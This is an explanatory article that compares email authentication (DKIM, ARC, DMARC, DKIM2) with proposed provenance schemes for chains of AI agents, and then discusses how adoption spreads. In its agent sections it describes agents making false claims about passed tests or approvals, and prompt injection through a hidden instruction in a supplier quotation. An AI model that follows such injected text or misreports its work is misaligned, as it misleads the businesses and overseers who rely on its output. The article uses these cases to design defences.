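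MCP servers can require an access token, a credential that lets a client use them. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server must check that a token is meant for it and may not pass the token to another server. This stops a careless or dishonest server from using a client's token elsewhere, but it also means the token covers only one hop, as SPF does. Authorization is optional in MCP, so operators can omit even this check.

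A2A's signature covers the Agent Card, a file in which an agent publishes its address, abilities and login requirements. *Card Signing*, a guide for users of the AG2 agent framework, explains that someone who alters the card could direct calls to another machine or remove a login requirement. Signing the card and checking the signature are both optional. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client checks the signature by converting the card to a standard form, as a DKIM verifier does with an email, and fetching the key from an address given with the signature. A forger could give the address of their own key, so the client also needs a list of signers it accepts. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* leaves the choice of signers to the operator.

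Ghosh (2026) points out in *PCM* that the messages are unsigned even if the card is signed. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also makes it a principle that agents can work together without revealing their plans or tools. Orders.example therefore can't rely on the protocol to show how summary.example arrived at its two lines.

| Part of the protocol | What it protects | How far it reaches |
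|---|---|---|
| MCP access token | permission to use one server | one hop |
| Encrypted connection | data in transit | one hop |
| A2A card signature | the agent's published description | anyone who reads the card |
| MCP trace identifiers | nothing, since they are unsigned labels | several hops |

Email's failures suggest five questions for any design that would fill this gap:

1. Do the signed records show what changed?
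2. Must the receiver trust each hop's word?
3. Does the previous hop confirm the next one?
4. Does a signature cover the intended recipient?
5. What happens at a hop that does not take part?

### HDP and the person who authorized the task

Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) connects an agent's action to the person who authorized it. In *HDP*, Dalugoda (2026) argues that existing systems lose this connection when one agent delegates to another. The paper cites a survey that found that only one of 30 deployed agent systems signed its requests.

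Suppose that Ravi, a buyer, needs the pumps. His software issues a token, which the agents pass along and extend. After two hops, it might contain the following, with shortened and invented values:

```
session:    7f3a...      expires: in 24 hours
person:     Ravi
scope:      "Buy 50 pumps at no more than 200 each"
signature:  R
hop 1:      research.example  "Collected three quotations"  S1
hop 2:      summary.example   "Condensed the quotations"    S2
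```

The first signature, *R*, covers Ravi's name, the scope and the session. Each hop signature covers everything before it. For a third hop, the signer signs this text:

*R*, *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃′

Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the earlier hops with their signatures, and *h*₃′ is the new hop, not yet signed. If someone later changes the first hop, its signature and all later ones fail. The ARC seal protects earlier ARC sets in the same way.

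In version 0.1, however, all the signatures are made with the issuer's key. A receiver can verify the whole token with one public key and the session number, without looking anything up. But a valid *S*₂ shows only that the issuer recorded the hop, as Dalugoda concedes, not that summary.example took part. If the agents have to ask the issuer for each signature, the issuer must be reachable throughout the task. If they hold copies of its key instead, any of them could invent hops for the others or rewrite Ravi's authorization. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2.

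The token also has no hash of any text. Summary.example could replace its two lines with two different ones, and the token would still verify. The token's only description of summary.example's work is the phrase "Condensed the quotations", which summary.example supplied itself. The token doesn't enforce the scope either. If orders.example bought 500 pumps, the signature check would still pass, though an auditor could compare the order with Ravi's instruction.

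If an agent passes the token on without adding a hop, the chain remains valid but does not include that agent. An agent can also delete the last hop, because no later signature covers it and the remaining hops are still numbered without a gap. Dalugoda expects an audit to find actions that lack a matching hop, but the auditor needs a separate record of the actions to do that.

No hop in an HDP token names the agent that should act next. The session number stops someone from using a stolen token in a different session, but not in the same one. Dalugoda estimates that a token with ten hops would be 4 to 8 kilobytes and take less than 2 milliseconds to verify. The paper bases its case for HDP's security on the strength of the signatures and reports no attack experiments.

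### Handovers that both operators sign

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes a signed record that includes a hash of the agent's output, with a separate key for each operator. The operator's runtime is the software that runs the agent and releases its output. When the agent at summary.example finishes its two lines, the runtime hashes them and signs the record. The language model never has the key and does not fill in the signed fields. DKIM divides the work similarly, with the bank's server signing the message that Alice writes.

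This matters because a document can contain hidden instructions that a model follows, an attack called prompt injection. An instruction hidden in quotation C could change what the agent writes, but it could not make the agent sign as another company. The signed record would still show which operator released the manipulated text.

Each record also refers to the record of the previous hop (the parent). Liu and Yu compared three ways of making that link. In a linked list, the new record contains a hash of the parent's record. A variant uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all earlier records into one. Only the new hop (the child) signs the link in these two designs, while both parent and child sign it in the third.

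The difference shows when a thief steals summary.example's key. With either of the first two designs, the thief can write a new record and name research.example as its parent, because research.example's record is visible and its consent is not required. With the third, both companies have to sign the same text:

*t* = (*label*, *H*(*v*<sub>parent</sub>), *v*<sub>child</sub>)

*H*(*v*<sub>parent</sub>) is the hash of the parent's record, and *v*<sub>child</sub> is the child's record, which includes the hash of its output but whose list of handover signatures is still empty. The label prevents anyone from reusing the signature in another protocol. A thief who has only the child's key can't supply the parent's signature.

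| Design | Who signs the link | Time to check the links, per hop | Forged parent claim with a stolen child key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | child | 24.3 microseconds | accepted |
| Merkle variant | child | 72.7 microseconds | accepted |
| Co-signed | parent and child | 499.2 microseconds | rejected |

These times do not include checking the output itself. In a test on three servers in separate Amazon data center zones, a complete check of the co-signed design averaged 5.0 milliseconds, and the verifier accepted all 1,000 valid paths. It rejected a replayed record, an unregistered parent and a key that its owner had withdrawn. When the parent refused to sign, the child could not issue a record.

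Liu and Yu also ran a small workflow with real agent software. A parent agent found another agent through its A2A card, and that agent called an MCP tool and wrote a text with a Llama 3.1 model. The co-signed records passed verification in all 30 tasks that used them. These tasks took 813 milliseconds on average, compared with 771 without any records, and the extra 42 milliseconds was small next to the time the model needed.

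In another 27,000 trials, the verifiers accepted none of the deliberately damaged chains. This shows that the program follows its rules, but the rules may not cover every attack. The same two researchers controlled all the operators, so the tests do not show how independent companies would manage keys or settle disputes over refused signatures.

The main limit is that someone has to decide who may join the registry, the verifier's list of accepted operators and their keys. Liu and Yu state that the design does not protect an open system in which attackers can register themselves, since the verifier can't distinguish them from legitimate operators. An email receiver has the same problem with an ARC sealer it doesn't know.

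The receiver must also trust each operator's runtime, though special hardware could reduce that need. Some processors can run a program in isolation from the machine's owner and give a remote party signed evidence of which program it is. This could help orders.example confirm that summary.example runs the agreed signing software. But *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists combining such evidence across several agents as an open problem. Even perfect evidence of which program ran would not show that its summary was correct.

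Co-signing also requires the parent to be online when the child finishes, and the handover fails if the parent does not respond. In DKIM2, the bank names the mailing list as the next recipient when it sends the message, so the list can forward the message later even if the bank's server is down.

### PCM and evidence from a separate log

Under both HDP and the co-signed design, an agent can claim that it ran a test or got a person's approval, but a valid signature does not show that the claim is true. As a remedy, Ghosh proposes Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), in which certain claims must carry evidence written by a party other than the agent.

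The evidence comes from a signer, a service that the agent uses but can't control. Each of the agent's tool calls goes to the signer, which records it in a log. The agent can't write to the log, and nobody can remove an entry without changing the log's overall hash. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the relevant entries, each with a short series of hashes that proves the entry belongs to the log. The signer signs the whole message, and the receiver can check everything without contacting the agent or the signer.

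PCM distinguishes between what the agent reported and what someone else observed. For the claim that a software test passed, the receiver gets these results:

| Evidence in the message | Result |
|---|---|
| A separate program ran the test and recorded success | proven |
| Only the agent reported success | unproven |
| None | unproven |
| A separate program ran the test and recorded failure | failed |

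ARC has no equivalent of "unproven" for a result that only the sealer reported.

The signature also covers a `to` field, so a receiver can reject a message meant for someone else. To prevent replay, the receiver stores each message's random number and by default rejects messages more than five minutes old. After a restart, it rejects anything signed earlier, since it may have lost those numbers.

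A message can also carry grants, which record what a person has allowed. If Alice approves refunds of up to $200 on an order, an agent may delegate a limit of $100 to another agent but not $300. The receiver checks every step. But the same signer has to sign the message and all the grants, so a series of grants can't run from one company's signer to another's. The log entries also have to come from the sender's own session, so summary.example can't use entries from research.example's log as evidence for its claims.

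Ghosh tested PCM with 926 messages built from real test runs, downloads, file changes and approvals. 712 of the messages were lies, such as citing an approval for a different amount. The table shows how many lies a receiver would accept under several kinds of check.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 |
| A2A with a signed Agent Card | 712 |
| The sender's signature on each request, with replay checks | 682 |
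| Proof that a record is in a public log | 550 |
| Signed permission for a purchase | 504 |
| PCM | 10 |

In the third row, a liar signs a false message with their own key, just as a spammer can put a valid DKIM signature on spam.

The comparison favors PCM somewhat. Ghosh chose the lies and modeled the other systems from their specifications instead of running their software. Most of the lies concerned tests, websites or files, and systems for authorizing purchases were never meant to check such claims. The result for PCM is still informative because Ghosh set a target of zero accepted lies beforehand and reported that PCM missed it.

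All ten accepted lies used stale evidence. In five, a test had passed and then failed after someone changed the code, but the sender cited the genuine log entry for the earlier pass. PCM can prove that an event happened, but not that its result still holds. A supplier's old quotation could mislead orders.example in the same way after the supplier had sold its stock.

PCM has only four types of claim: a test passed, a person approved something, the agent reached a website, or the agent wrote a particular file. Summary.example could prove that its agent had contacted research.example and saved a file with a certain hash, but PCM has no claim type for whether the file is a faithful summary.

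Ghosh's tests assume a dishonest agent but an honest signer. This assumption is reasonable when a company wants to protect its partners from an agent that has followed a hidden instruction. If summary.example itself is dishonest and runs its own signer, it can record events that never happened. The receiver then has to decide whether to believe the company, as it does with an ARC sealer.

### CONTINUITY and permitted changes

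None of these three designs checks whether an intermediary was allowed to make a particular change. Zheng and Yang (2026) write in *CONTINUITY*, "Re-signing at every hop does not solve this". A faulty intermediary can still sign a wrong output.

In the paper's example, an agent proposes to pay "merchant 9", and another program replaces that name with a bank account number. An attacker who controls that program can insert their own account number and sign the result. Every signature is valid, and the action is still a payment, which is an approved type.

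Under CONTINUITY, the program has to produce a receipt with the hashes of its input and output and a list of the fields it changed. For the pump order, it could look like this:

```
step:       look up account
signer:     payments.orders.example
input:      sha256:Lm4vTe...
output:     sha256:Ry7bKs...
changed:    payee
evidence:   directory.example confirms "supplier A" = account 4417
signature:  Qd9wFn...
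```

The verifier compares the two versions itself and rejects the receipt if the list is incomplete. It then looks up the rule for each changed field. The rule here lets the program replace a supplier's name with an account number only if a trusted directory has signed that exact pair. The program can't create the directory's signature, so the attacker's account number fails. A change to any field without a rule, such as the quantity, also fails.

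DKIM2 would let a receiver recover the old payee, but the receiver would still have to decide whether the change was harmful. CONTINUITY can automate that decision for changes that someone has written rules for in advance.

The design has a similar rule for values from untrusted documents. A price in a supplier's quotation can go into an order only if a trusted checker has signed a release for that value, that field and that task. The release also sets limits, such as a price between 1 and 20,000 cents. Without a release, the system holds the order for a person to review. When all the checks pass, it issues a single-use permit for one exact action, which names the system that may carry it out.

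Zheng and Yang tested the design with 2,560 simulated attacks, and none caused a harmful action. All 700 legitimate tasks went through, and the system held all 200 tasks that lacked a necessary release. The strongest incomplete version they tested for comparison let through 65.6% of the attacks. That version checked an action at the start and protected its final form from changes, but did not check how the action had changed in between.

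These results are weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed in practice. The researchers used no language model, and their attacks were variations on 32 faults they had designed the system to stop. They implemented only one kind of permitted change, replacing a name with an address. They state that the zero is not an estimate of real-world risk.

A company also has to list every step, signer and rule before the chain runs. This works better for a payment system that one company controls than for a chain of agents that choose their partners as they go. The checks also protect only actions that require a permit, so an agent that can call the bank directly can avoid every check.

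Nobody can write a fixed rule for judging whether a summary is fair. A company could have a person or another model approve and sign each summary, but the verifier would have to trust that approval.

### The agent designs beside DKIM, ARC and DKIM2

The table answers the five questions for the three email methods and the four agent designs.

| Design | Do the records show what changed? | Must the receiver trust each hop's word? | Does the previous hop confirm the next? | Does a signature cover the recipient? | Effect of a hop that does not take part |
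|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKIM | no | no, but most edits break the signature | no | no | none, unless it edits signed parts |
| ARC | no | yes, from the reported pass to the last edit | no | no | an edit breaks the chain; otherwise the hop is missing from it |
| DKIM2 | yes, except after a null recipe | no, except after a null recipe | yes, by naming it as recipient | yes | an edit or a new address breaks the chain |
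| HDP 0.1 | no | yes | no, the issuer signs every hop | no, only the session | the chain is valid but omits the hop |
| Liu and Yu, co-signed | no, only hashes | yes, about the content | yes, by signing the handover | no | later hops can't link to it |
| PCM | no | not the agent's, but its signer's | only for grants under one signer | yes | the receiver has only that hop's word |
| CONTINUITY | yes, for listed fields | no, but it must trust the rules and those who confirm changes | no, a policy fixes the order | yes, for the final action | the verifier rejects the chain |

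Only DKIM2 and CONTINUITY show what changed, but neither suits a free-text summary. A summary keeps too few of the original lines for a DKIM2 recipe to be short, and it has no separate fields for CONTINUITY's rules to apply to.

The agent designs also differ from email in how a receiver gets its keys. Bob's server can look up any domain's key in the DNS, even if it has never received mail from that domain. PCM, CONTINUITY and the co-signed design require the receiver to choose its trusted keys beforehand. HDP comes closest to email, because an issuer can publish its key at a standard web address. The receiver can then easily look up an unknown issuer's key, but it still has to decide whether to trust that issuer.

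### The pump order with co-signed handovers

Suppose the three companies use the co-signed design and have one another's keys in their registries. The suppliers do not take part. Orders.example receives the two-line summary with these records, shortened here and with invented hashes:

```
Record 1
  operator:    research.example
  output:      sha256:Jk5tVb...   (36 lines)
  parent:      none
  signature:   research.example

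Record 2
  operator:    summary.example
  output:      sha256:Nf7kQa...   (2 lines)
  parent:      record 1
  handover:    signed by research.example and summary.example
  signature:   summary.example
```

Before it places the order, orders.example makes these checks:

1. It finds both companies' keys in its registry and verifies their signatures on the records.
2. It hashes the two lines and compares the result with record 2.
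3. It hashes record 1 and confirms that record 2 refers to it. It also checks that it has received as many records as record 2 declares.
4. It verifies both signatures on the handover.
5. It checks that the records have not expired and that it has not received them before.

If all the checks pass, orders.example can confirm that summary.example released exactly these two lines, and that research.example released some text with the first hash and agreed to the handover. This is more than MCP or A2A alone would show, and more than HDP would, because the records are tied to the text.

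The next table shows which problems the checks would detect.

| What happened | Result at orders.example |
|---|---|
| Someone changed the price from 180 to 18 in transit | fail, because the hash does not match |
| A thief with summary.example's key wrote a new summary and named research.example as parent | fail, because research.example did not sign the handover |
| The agent at summary.example wrote 18 by mistake | pass |
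| A hidden instruction in quotation C made the agent recommend supplier C | pass |
| The agent also used a fourth document | pass |
| Summary.example left out record 1 and signed a new record with no parent | pass, as a chain that starts at summary.example |
| Someone sent the same summary and records to another buyer with the same registry | pass there, until the records expire |

In the sixth case, orders.example could notice that research.example was missing if it expected that company to be involved. An ARC sealer can likewise discard an earlier chain and begin a new one under its own name. The last case is a replay, which works because record 2 does not specify who should receive the summary.

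To check the price, orders.example would still have to get the 36 lines from research.example and read them. Even then, it could confirm only that research.example had released those lines. The suppliers signed nothing, so research.example could have invented a quotation.

The co-signed handover allows a check that email lacks. Research.example signs it after summary.example has finished, and the text it signs includes the summary's hash. It could first ask to see the two-line summary, compare it with the quotations it already has, and refuse to sign if the price were wrong. Liu and Yu require only that the parent agree to the handover, so the companies would have to add this check by contract. Orders.example could not tell from the signature whether research.example had read the summary.

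## Partial adoption and who sets the rules

The pump order could carry co-signed records only because the agent operators and the buyer all used the same design and had one another's keys. But some companies adopt a scheme years before others, and until all of them have, receivers must decide how to treat incomplete chains. Email operators have had this problem since SPF, and a few very large receivers eventually changed the situation by setting their own rules.

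### How many chains are complete

Suppose four systems handle each message, starting with the author's, and each takes part in a provenance scheme with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chain is complete only if all four take part, which happens with probability *p*⁴. If *p* is 0.8, only about 41% of chains are complete (0.8⁴ = 0.4096).

Suppose 10,000 messages arrive, 100 of them are forgeries, and no forger can produce a complete chain. A receiver with a strict policy refuses every message with an incomplete chain.

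| Systems taking part | Complete chains among honest messages | Honest messages refused | Forgeries among refused messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 9,281 | 1.1% |
| 80% | 41% | 5,845 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 66% | 3,405 | 2.9% |
| 95% | 81% | 1,836 | 5.2% |
| 99% | 96% | 390 | 20% |

At 80% adoption, a gap in the chain raises the probability of forgery from 1% to 1.7%, which is too little to justify refusing a message. The strict policy stops all 100 forgeries but refuses about 58 honest messages for each forgery stopped. In about two-thirds of those honest messages, the author's own system took part and a later one did not, so the policy also penalizes organizations that have upgraded. Yahoo's policy of April 2014 did similar harm, since many of the people who lost their subscriptions had no connection with Yahoo.

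The 41% figure holds only if each system in a chain takes part independently of the others. If the systems that don't take part tend to appear in the same chains, up to 80% of chains could be complete, but if no chain has more than one of them, only 20% are.

Nobody is in a hurry to go first, also because early adopters bear the full burden of joining for almost no benefit. A system that joins completes a chain only if the other three already take part. The probability of that is *p*³, which is 0.1% when a tenth of systems have adopted the scheme and 51% when four-fifths have.

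Mail sent directly is much easier to authenticate than mail that passes through a forwarder or mailing list, because only the sender and the receiver need to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. If 80% of senders authenticate their mail, a receiver that checks can authenticate direct mail from that 80%. The rules that drove adoption applied to direct mail.

### The bulk-sender rules

DMARC spread slowly at first. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of SPF records, cites earlier surveys in which 0.5% of the million most popular domains had a DMARC record in 2014 and 5.1% had one in 2018.

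A government order raised adoption faster. In 2017, the United States directed its civilian federal agencies to set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC within a year and to move to `p=reject`. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that adoption among those agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months, and later to over 99%. But the directive covered only organizations the government could command.

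Google and Yahoo had a different kind of power, because most bulk senders need to reach Gmail and Yahoo users. In October 2023, Google announced rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*), and Yahoo backed the same changes. From February 2024, these senders needed SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, and the domain in the From header of direct mail had to align with the SPF or DKIM domain. Google's *Email sender guidelines* allow the DMARC policy to be `p=none`. Smaller senders need only SPF or DKIM.

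A company can't escape the threshold by dividing its mail between subdomains. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* classifies a firm that sends 2,500 messages a day from its main domain and 2,500 from a subdomain as a bulk sender. A firm that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. Google enforced the rules gradually at first, then announced in November 2025 that it was increasing temporary and permanent rejections. According to its table of penalties, a sender without a DMARC record loses only access to delivery support, although the same page lists an error code for slowing down mail from such senders.

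Microsoft followed with similar rules for Outlook.com and its other consumer addresses. Puneeth (2025) announced them in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* on April 2, 2025, and changed the penalty on April 29, six days before they took effect. According to Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, mail that breaks the rules goes to the junk folder, and Microsoft may start rejecting it later, but *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* describes outright rejection. Microsoft, too, accepts `p=none`.

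### What the rules achieved

According to Google figures cited in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages after the new requirements, or 265 billion fewer in 2024. Kumaran wrote that an earlier Gmail rule, which required some form of authentication from every sender, had already reduced such messages by 75%. Both figures are Google's own measurements, and they count unauthenticated mail rather than fraud, so a spammer who signs mail with their own domain helps lower the count.

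DNS records are easier for outsiders to count. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* found valid DMARC records on 29.1% of the top 1.8 million domains in 2023, 47.7% in 2025 and 52.1% in early 2026. EasyDMARC sells DMARC services, but Berezin also sees a jump in adoption when the 2024 rules arrived, in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*.

Publishing a record isn't enough to stop forgeries, because under `p=none`, receivers are not asked to act on them. The table also includes Chenard's scan from *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*. A domain counts as enforcing if its policy is `quarantine` or `reject`.

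| Source | Date in 2026 | Domains examined | Publish DMARC | Publishers that enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyDMARC | early in the year | top 1.8 million | 52.1% | 44% |
| Berezin | July 18 | top 1 million | about 46% | 46.9% |
| Chenard | August 14 | 99,300 of the top 100,000 | 58.1% | 64.0% |

Chenard's enforcement figure is higher, probably because the sample contains only the most popular sites. Berezin also leaves out domains that apply their policy to only part of their mail. The enforcing share in Berezin's data fell by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. The most common record, on 58,064 domains, was `v=DMARC1; p=none;`, which gives no address for reports. Berezin concludes that much of the internet did only the minimum that the large receivers had required.

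The federal directive supports that explanation, since it required `p=reject` as well as a record. The companies' lower requirement was still sensible. If Google had required `p=reject` from every bulk sender in 2024, many would have adopted it before identifying all the systems that sent their mail, and receivers would have rejected more mailing-list messages.

### The standard came after the rules

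DMARC was first published as an RFC in 2015, but that version, RFC 7489, was only informational, according to PowerDMARC's *DMARC RFC 9989, 9990, and 9991 Replace RFC 7489*. Yahoo and AOL had used a draft for their strict policies in 2014. Serious work on the new version began shortly after the ARC protocol was finished in 2019, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). The standards-track version, RFC 9989, appeared on May 20, 2026, and RFC 9990 and RFC 9991 cover the two kinds of report.

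The first standards-track RFC for DMARC came eleven years after the first RFC. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft set rules that made DMARC a practical requirement while its specification was still informational. The IETF supplied a common format, but it can't make anyone use it.

### DKIM2's timetable

DKIM2 is also behind schedule. These dates come from the IETF's records and from CaptainDNS, which follows the working group.

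| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Planned date for the group to adopt a specification |
| November 1–2, 2025 | Developers work on code at a hackathon in Montreal |
| December 31, 2025 | Planned date for submitting all documents for IETF approval |
| March 24, 2026 | The group publishes its first draft of the specification |
| July 24, 2026 | The group discusses open issues in Vienna |
| November 1, 2026 | Revision 09 appears, still a working-group document |

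The developers' report from the hackathon, published by the IETF (2025), states that they were "still each working by ourselves" and had not tested their programs against one another. They had done so by the Vienna meeting, where the slides, IETF's *DKIM2 Open Issues* (2026), mention interworking experiments in discussing whether to forbid a system from adding a new `Message-Instance` field when it has changed nothing. The draft already contained some prohibitions on this. Such details matter because a receiver that enforces a prohibition will refuse mail from a sender that overlooked it.

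The slides also include the case for removing null recipes for header fields, and a request for anyone who has a use for them to speak up. If a message passes through the same server twice, the server can't determine which pass a returning error report concerns. Undoing every change on the way back solves this, but a null recipe can't be undone.

Advice for operators can become outdated while the specification is still changing. Suped's *IETF DKIM working group publishes first DKIM2 best practices draft* warns that the September advice for operators still discusses two request flags that the October specification removed.

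According to a blog post by Postbox Services, Stalwart was the first mail server to support DKIM2, and SocketLabs completed the first full exchange between independent systems. Postbox reports that DKIM2's designers expect trials at major providers by the end of 2026. It expects a finished RFC 12 to 18 months after the post's publication and broad use no earlier than the late 2020s. This timeline may be optimistic, since earlier dates have been missed.

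Domain owners will have little to do, since DKIM2 uses the same DNS key records as DKIM. Mail services, lists and forwarders will do most of the work, and the chain is complete only if every one that handles a message supports DKIM2. If Alice's bank, the mailing list and the alumni server each independently support it with probability 0.8, the chain is complete for 51% of her messages. Bob's server can't reasonably refuse the rest. Google and Yahoo, whose rules spread DMARC, could also speed up the adoption of DKIM2, and engineers from both companies are among the specification's editors.

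### A coordination problem solved, or costs passed on?

Supporters of the large receivers can argue that these companies solved a coordination problem. No single sender gained much from authenticating its mail while most others didn't, and no small receiver was in a position to refuse unauthenticated mail, but Gmail was. Its rules gave each sender a reason to authenticate regardless of what other senders did. Microsoft's rules are nearly the same, so a sender that complies with one set has little more to do to comply with the other. Google also accommodated honest intermediaries by not requiring DMARC alignment for forwarded or mailing list messages.

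Operators of forwarding services have fared less well. Ohio State University ended its lifetime mail forwarding service for alumni and retirees on December 31, 2024. Its *Email Forwarding Overview for Alumni and Retirees* explains that Gmail, Yahoo, Apple and others had tightened their controls and that more and more forwarded messages were not arriving. The university's own mail also suffered, because other providers increasingly treated the forwarded messages as spam. Changes at the large providers caused similar trouble for alumni forwarding at McMaster University, which had resolved the problem by November 18, 2025, according to its *IT Notice* (2025).

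Clubs have the same difficulty with addresses such as "treasurer@", which pass mail on to whoever holds the post. *The Death of Email Forwarding* (2025), by the hosting company Mythic Beasts, describes forwarding as less and less reliable. Letting Gmail collect the mail from a mailbox at the host is a tolerable workaround for one person, but it doesn't work for a committee address that sends copies to several people.

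Google's exemption for forwarded mail doesn't prevent these failures, partly because Gmail considers more than alignment. If an alumni server forwards spam that its users receive, Gmail may count that spam against the server. Google's *Best practices for forwarding email to Gmail* therefore advises forwarders to filter out spam first, use their own domain on the envelope, leave the subject and body unchanged, and add ARC headers. All of this work falls to the forwarder, and a list that adds a subject tag can't follow the advice to leave the subject unchanged.

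In early 2024, Google's requirements for bulk senders included adding ARC headers if they regularly forwarded mail, as quoted in Tor Project's *Do we meet the newest Gmail bulk sender requirements?*. The current list omits this requirement. Forwarders that added ARC headers in 2024 may have to make different changes to support DKIM2.

Berezin found that the share of popular domains that receive mail and run their own server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. The decline was well under way before 2024, and companies have other reasons to stop running mail servers, so it can't simply be blamed on the 2024 rules. Google and Microsoft now receive mail for 38.6% of these domains, which shows how much a decision by two companies can affect everyone else.

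The coordination argument is convincing for direct mail, where the sender pays for authentication and gets its mail delivered in return, but weak for forwarding. The alumni office pays to protect messages between two other parties, has no say in the rules, and can't make the sender sign. Nobody has measured the total cost to forwarders, and a few universities and a hosting company are a small sample. Still, Ohio State's decision is what one would expect from an intermediary that pays for a service that earns it little.

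### Who could set rules for agents

The IETF could define a signed record for agents, as it did for email. In 2026, its most demanding work on provenance across hops is DKIM2, but DKIM2's recipes don't suit agents that rewrite everything.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP and A2A, is closer to the software that agents already use. Its protocols require much less, since MCP's trace identifiers are unsigned and A2A's card signatures are optional. The foundation could give both protocols a standard place for signed records without deciding what every record must contain.

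The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, could specify formats and tests, but private companies can generally ignore its guidance unless a law, contract or purchasing rule makes it binding. A federal directive like the one for DMARC could make it binding for agents that government agencies buy or run. Companies that supply those agents would then have a reason to support the format for other customers.

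Gmail had influence because it could reject messages, and none of these bodies can. Orders.example could refuse unsigned summaries, but it is one small buyer, and summary.example would probably sell to someone else. To have influence like Gmail's, a company would have to be too important for other agents to lose.

A large payment company might qualify, but it sees the payee and the amount and never the summary. It could therefore demand proof that Ravi authorized the purchase, but not that the summary was accurate. An online marketplace could require each order to identify the company whose agent is placing it. The closest match to Gmail would be the operator of a widely used AI assistant that receives text from many outside agents. It could refuse text without a signed record, and it would have enough traffic to notice which agents' records are unreliable. It might also run agents in the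 middle of other companies' chains, and would then be setting rules for its competitors.

It would be easiest for any of these companies to start by requiring records only from the agent that connects to it directly. If it required complete records from four companies, each with an 80% chance of supporting them, it would turn away 59% of honest work. Gmail made the same choice when it required alignment for direct mail and exempted forwarded mail. For the pump order, such a rule would establish that summary.example sent the two lines, but not what the suppliers had written.
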